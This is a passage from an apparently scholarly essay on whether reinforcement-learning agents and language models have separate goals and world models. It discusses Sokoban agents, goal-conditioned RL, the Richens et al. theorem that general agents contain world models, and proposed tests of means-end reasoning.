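Experimenters could test how deeply the goal is built in. They could copy the internal activity that marks a target onto an ordinary square and see whether the agent takes a box there. They could then reward the agent for putting boxes on blue squares instead, and retrain only the weights that process the board. If it learned quickly, its knowledge of pushing would be reusable for a new goal, even though the goal was still in the weights. A harder test would be to reward it for gathering the boxes together anywhere, because it would then have no marked square to work backwards from.

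Training with a single goal also leaves it unclear which goal the agent has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door. Changing the goal during training could separate the two, if the agent were rewarded for reaching a door in some episodes and something red in others.

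### Agents trained on many goals

The obvious way to get a separate goal is to make it an input. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the network receives a goal in each episode, such as a place to reach, and uses the same weights for every goal.

In some of these systems, changing how the network represents the world changes where the agent goes. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes agents that head for places whose internal representations resemble the goal's, even when there is a shorter path to the goal. When the researchers gave one of four rooms a representation opposite to the goal's, the agent took a route around that room. The goal's representation therefore guides action, but it does so through resemblance, which doesn't require the agent to predict what its actions will do.

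Even when a goal is a separate input, its encoding can include knowledge of means. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) encodes a goal by how many steps away it is from every other state, which improved performance on a set of 20 tasks. This encoding contains enough information to recover the best route to the goal from any state. If one path closed, many of the distances would change for many goals at once, whereas Schulz's antelope would only have to correct its map.

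An important theorem concerns the knowledge such agents need. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most *δ* if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. They proved that, for *n* greater than 1, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out an estimate *P̂* such that

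|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

If *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the true value for sequences of 101 subgoals and within 0.024 for sequences of 1,001. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must contain more accurate information about its world.

The proof gives the agent choices that reveal how often an action works. Suppose a lever opens a gate 70 per cent of the time. The agent presses a red or blue button, then pulls the lever ten times. If it pressed red, it succeeds when the gate opens at most *k* times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds when the gate opens more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, red succeeds 35 per cent of the time, so a good agent presses blue. When *k* is 7, red succeeds 62 per cent of the time, so it presses red. An observer can infer from the button presses alone that the lever works about 70 per cent of the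 time.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents always failed completely at some goals, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to manage longer sequences. But the researchers also proved that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even a perfect one.

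The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can see the world's whole state, doesn't choose at random, and can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of the world, and shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough for the result to hold. It still assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

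That assumption excludes Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The Sokoban network also has only one goal, yet it learned part of a model of its world, so an agent doesn't need many goals to do that.

No realistic agent is equally good at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that any imperfect agent of the kind they studied will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal, so they look for guarantees about one action and its result at a time. An agent might have accurate information about the step a task depends on, such as logging in to a website, but be quite wrong about steps it never relies on.

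Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that a policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An antelope that stored the right response for every place and every sequence of goals would reveal the layout of its territory through its choices as fully as one that used a map. The theorem applies to both, but only the antelope with the map has general knowledge that it can combine with a new goal, as means-end reasoning requires.

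The theorem also doesn't establish how an agent could come to have goals of its own, or whether it would keep them in a separate state, because the agent's goal is supplied from outside.

Richens and colleagues nevertheless draw a lesson for evolution. They suggest that if an animal had to solve such tasks at the first attempt because failure could kill it, it would need a world model, whether or not it had a complicated social life or an uncertain food supply. But the theorem excludes states from which an agent can't return, and death is one. The suggestion also assumes that the animal has many long tasks to solve, and it might have them because of its social life or uncertain food supply.

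### Why failure is cheaper in training

A network can use every level it ruins to improve the same set of weights, whereas an animal can't learn from a fatal mistake. Each level lasts at most 120 steps, so a billion steps of training include more than eight million attempts.

Training therefore weakens Dennett's argument for testing actions in the head. Irreversible mistakes still favour planning in Sokoban because each level is different, and learning why one went wrong doesn't give the agent the solution to the next. If it always played the same level, it could learn, without predicting anything, to avoid every push that makes the level unsolvable. Irreversible mistakes can reproduce some of the pressure on animals, but only when the agent also faces new options.

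Because failure does agents little harm in training, designers can also separate learning about the world from pursuing goals. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) reports agents that learn representations by wandering at random and can then use them to reach goals. A small mammal that wandered at random among owls would be killed before it could benefit. The designers also specified what the agents should learn and the rules they use to plan, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't explain how animals acquire such mechanisms.

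Evolution may limit storage more tightly than training does. Genes guide a brain's development without specifying each connection, which Hubinger and colleagues call an "information funnel". This should favour compact methods, such as planning, over long lists of responses. Training adjusts each weight directly, so it puts less pressure on a model to be compact. In 2019 they also noted that developers usually used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favoured doing most of the work during training. Models that reason at length before answering have since shifted some of that work to when the model runs.

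### Knowledge inherited from text

Language models first learn to predict vast amounts of human writing, which is full of advice about how to achieve things. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for completing tasks. This training gives them many new options and changing goals, but it also gives them the knowledge that a means-end reasoner would otherwise have to gather.

Papineau's definition of a novel action takes account of what an animal's ancestors did. To apply it to a language model, we need to replace ancestors with the people who wrote the model's training text. A model that suggests running a tight jar lid under hot water may never have opened a jar, but many of those writers had. In Dennett's terms, the model is a Gregorian creature, which benefits from other people's discoveries.

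Sokoban can test different things depending on what the agent is told. The instructions in *MAGE* state the goal, explain that the agent can't pull boxes, and warn it not to push them into corners. The network that Guez and colleagues trained had to learn all this from its rewards.

A model may have such knowledge and still be unable to act on it. *SEED* (2026) trained a small model, with three billion weights, that processes images and text to play Sokoban on a six-by-six grid. After reinforcement learning, it solved 82 per cent of the puzzles. A prompting method averaged 7.4 per cent across Sokoban and a card game. It's unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from better planning and how much from reading the pictures correctly.

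Training on longer tasks may help models apply what they know elsewhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared training environments by how well agents trained in them did in other environments. Two of the most demanding were Sokoban, which averaged 44 steps, and a set of simulated science tasks, which averaged 43.5. The paper recommends environments with detailed states and long plans because they better preserve performance on unfamiliar tasks. Much of that ability could have come from text, so this training may not have created it. The paper also notes that language-model agents rely more on strong prior knowledge than on conventional search.

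Researchers can look for goals in these models' behaviour and in their internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two, partly because an agent with a mistaken picture of its surroundings may seem to have no goal even when it acts sensibly on that picture.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version of the revaluation test for AI agents. The experimenter makes an outcome worthless either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless. The first method resembles letting a rat taste spoiled food. The second has no equivalent for rats, and a model could pass because its training text contains many examples of people abandoning worthless things. The paper warns that a simple task like this can be solved in many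 ways.

A better test would use an invented world, with meaningless names for objects and rules that no text describes. The model would learn the rules while pursuing one goal, then receive another goal that it could reach only by combining the rules. Experimenters should compare it with a model that learned the same rules but was trained on far less text. If only the first model succeeded, its ability to combine rules probably came from the text. If both succeeded, the new options and changing goals in their later training would be a more plausible source.
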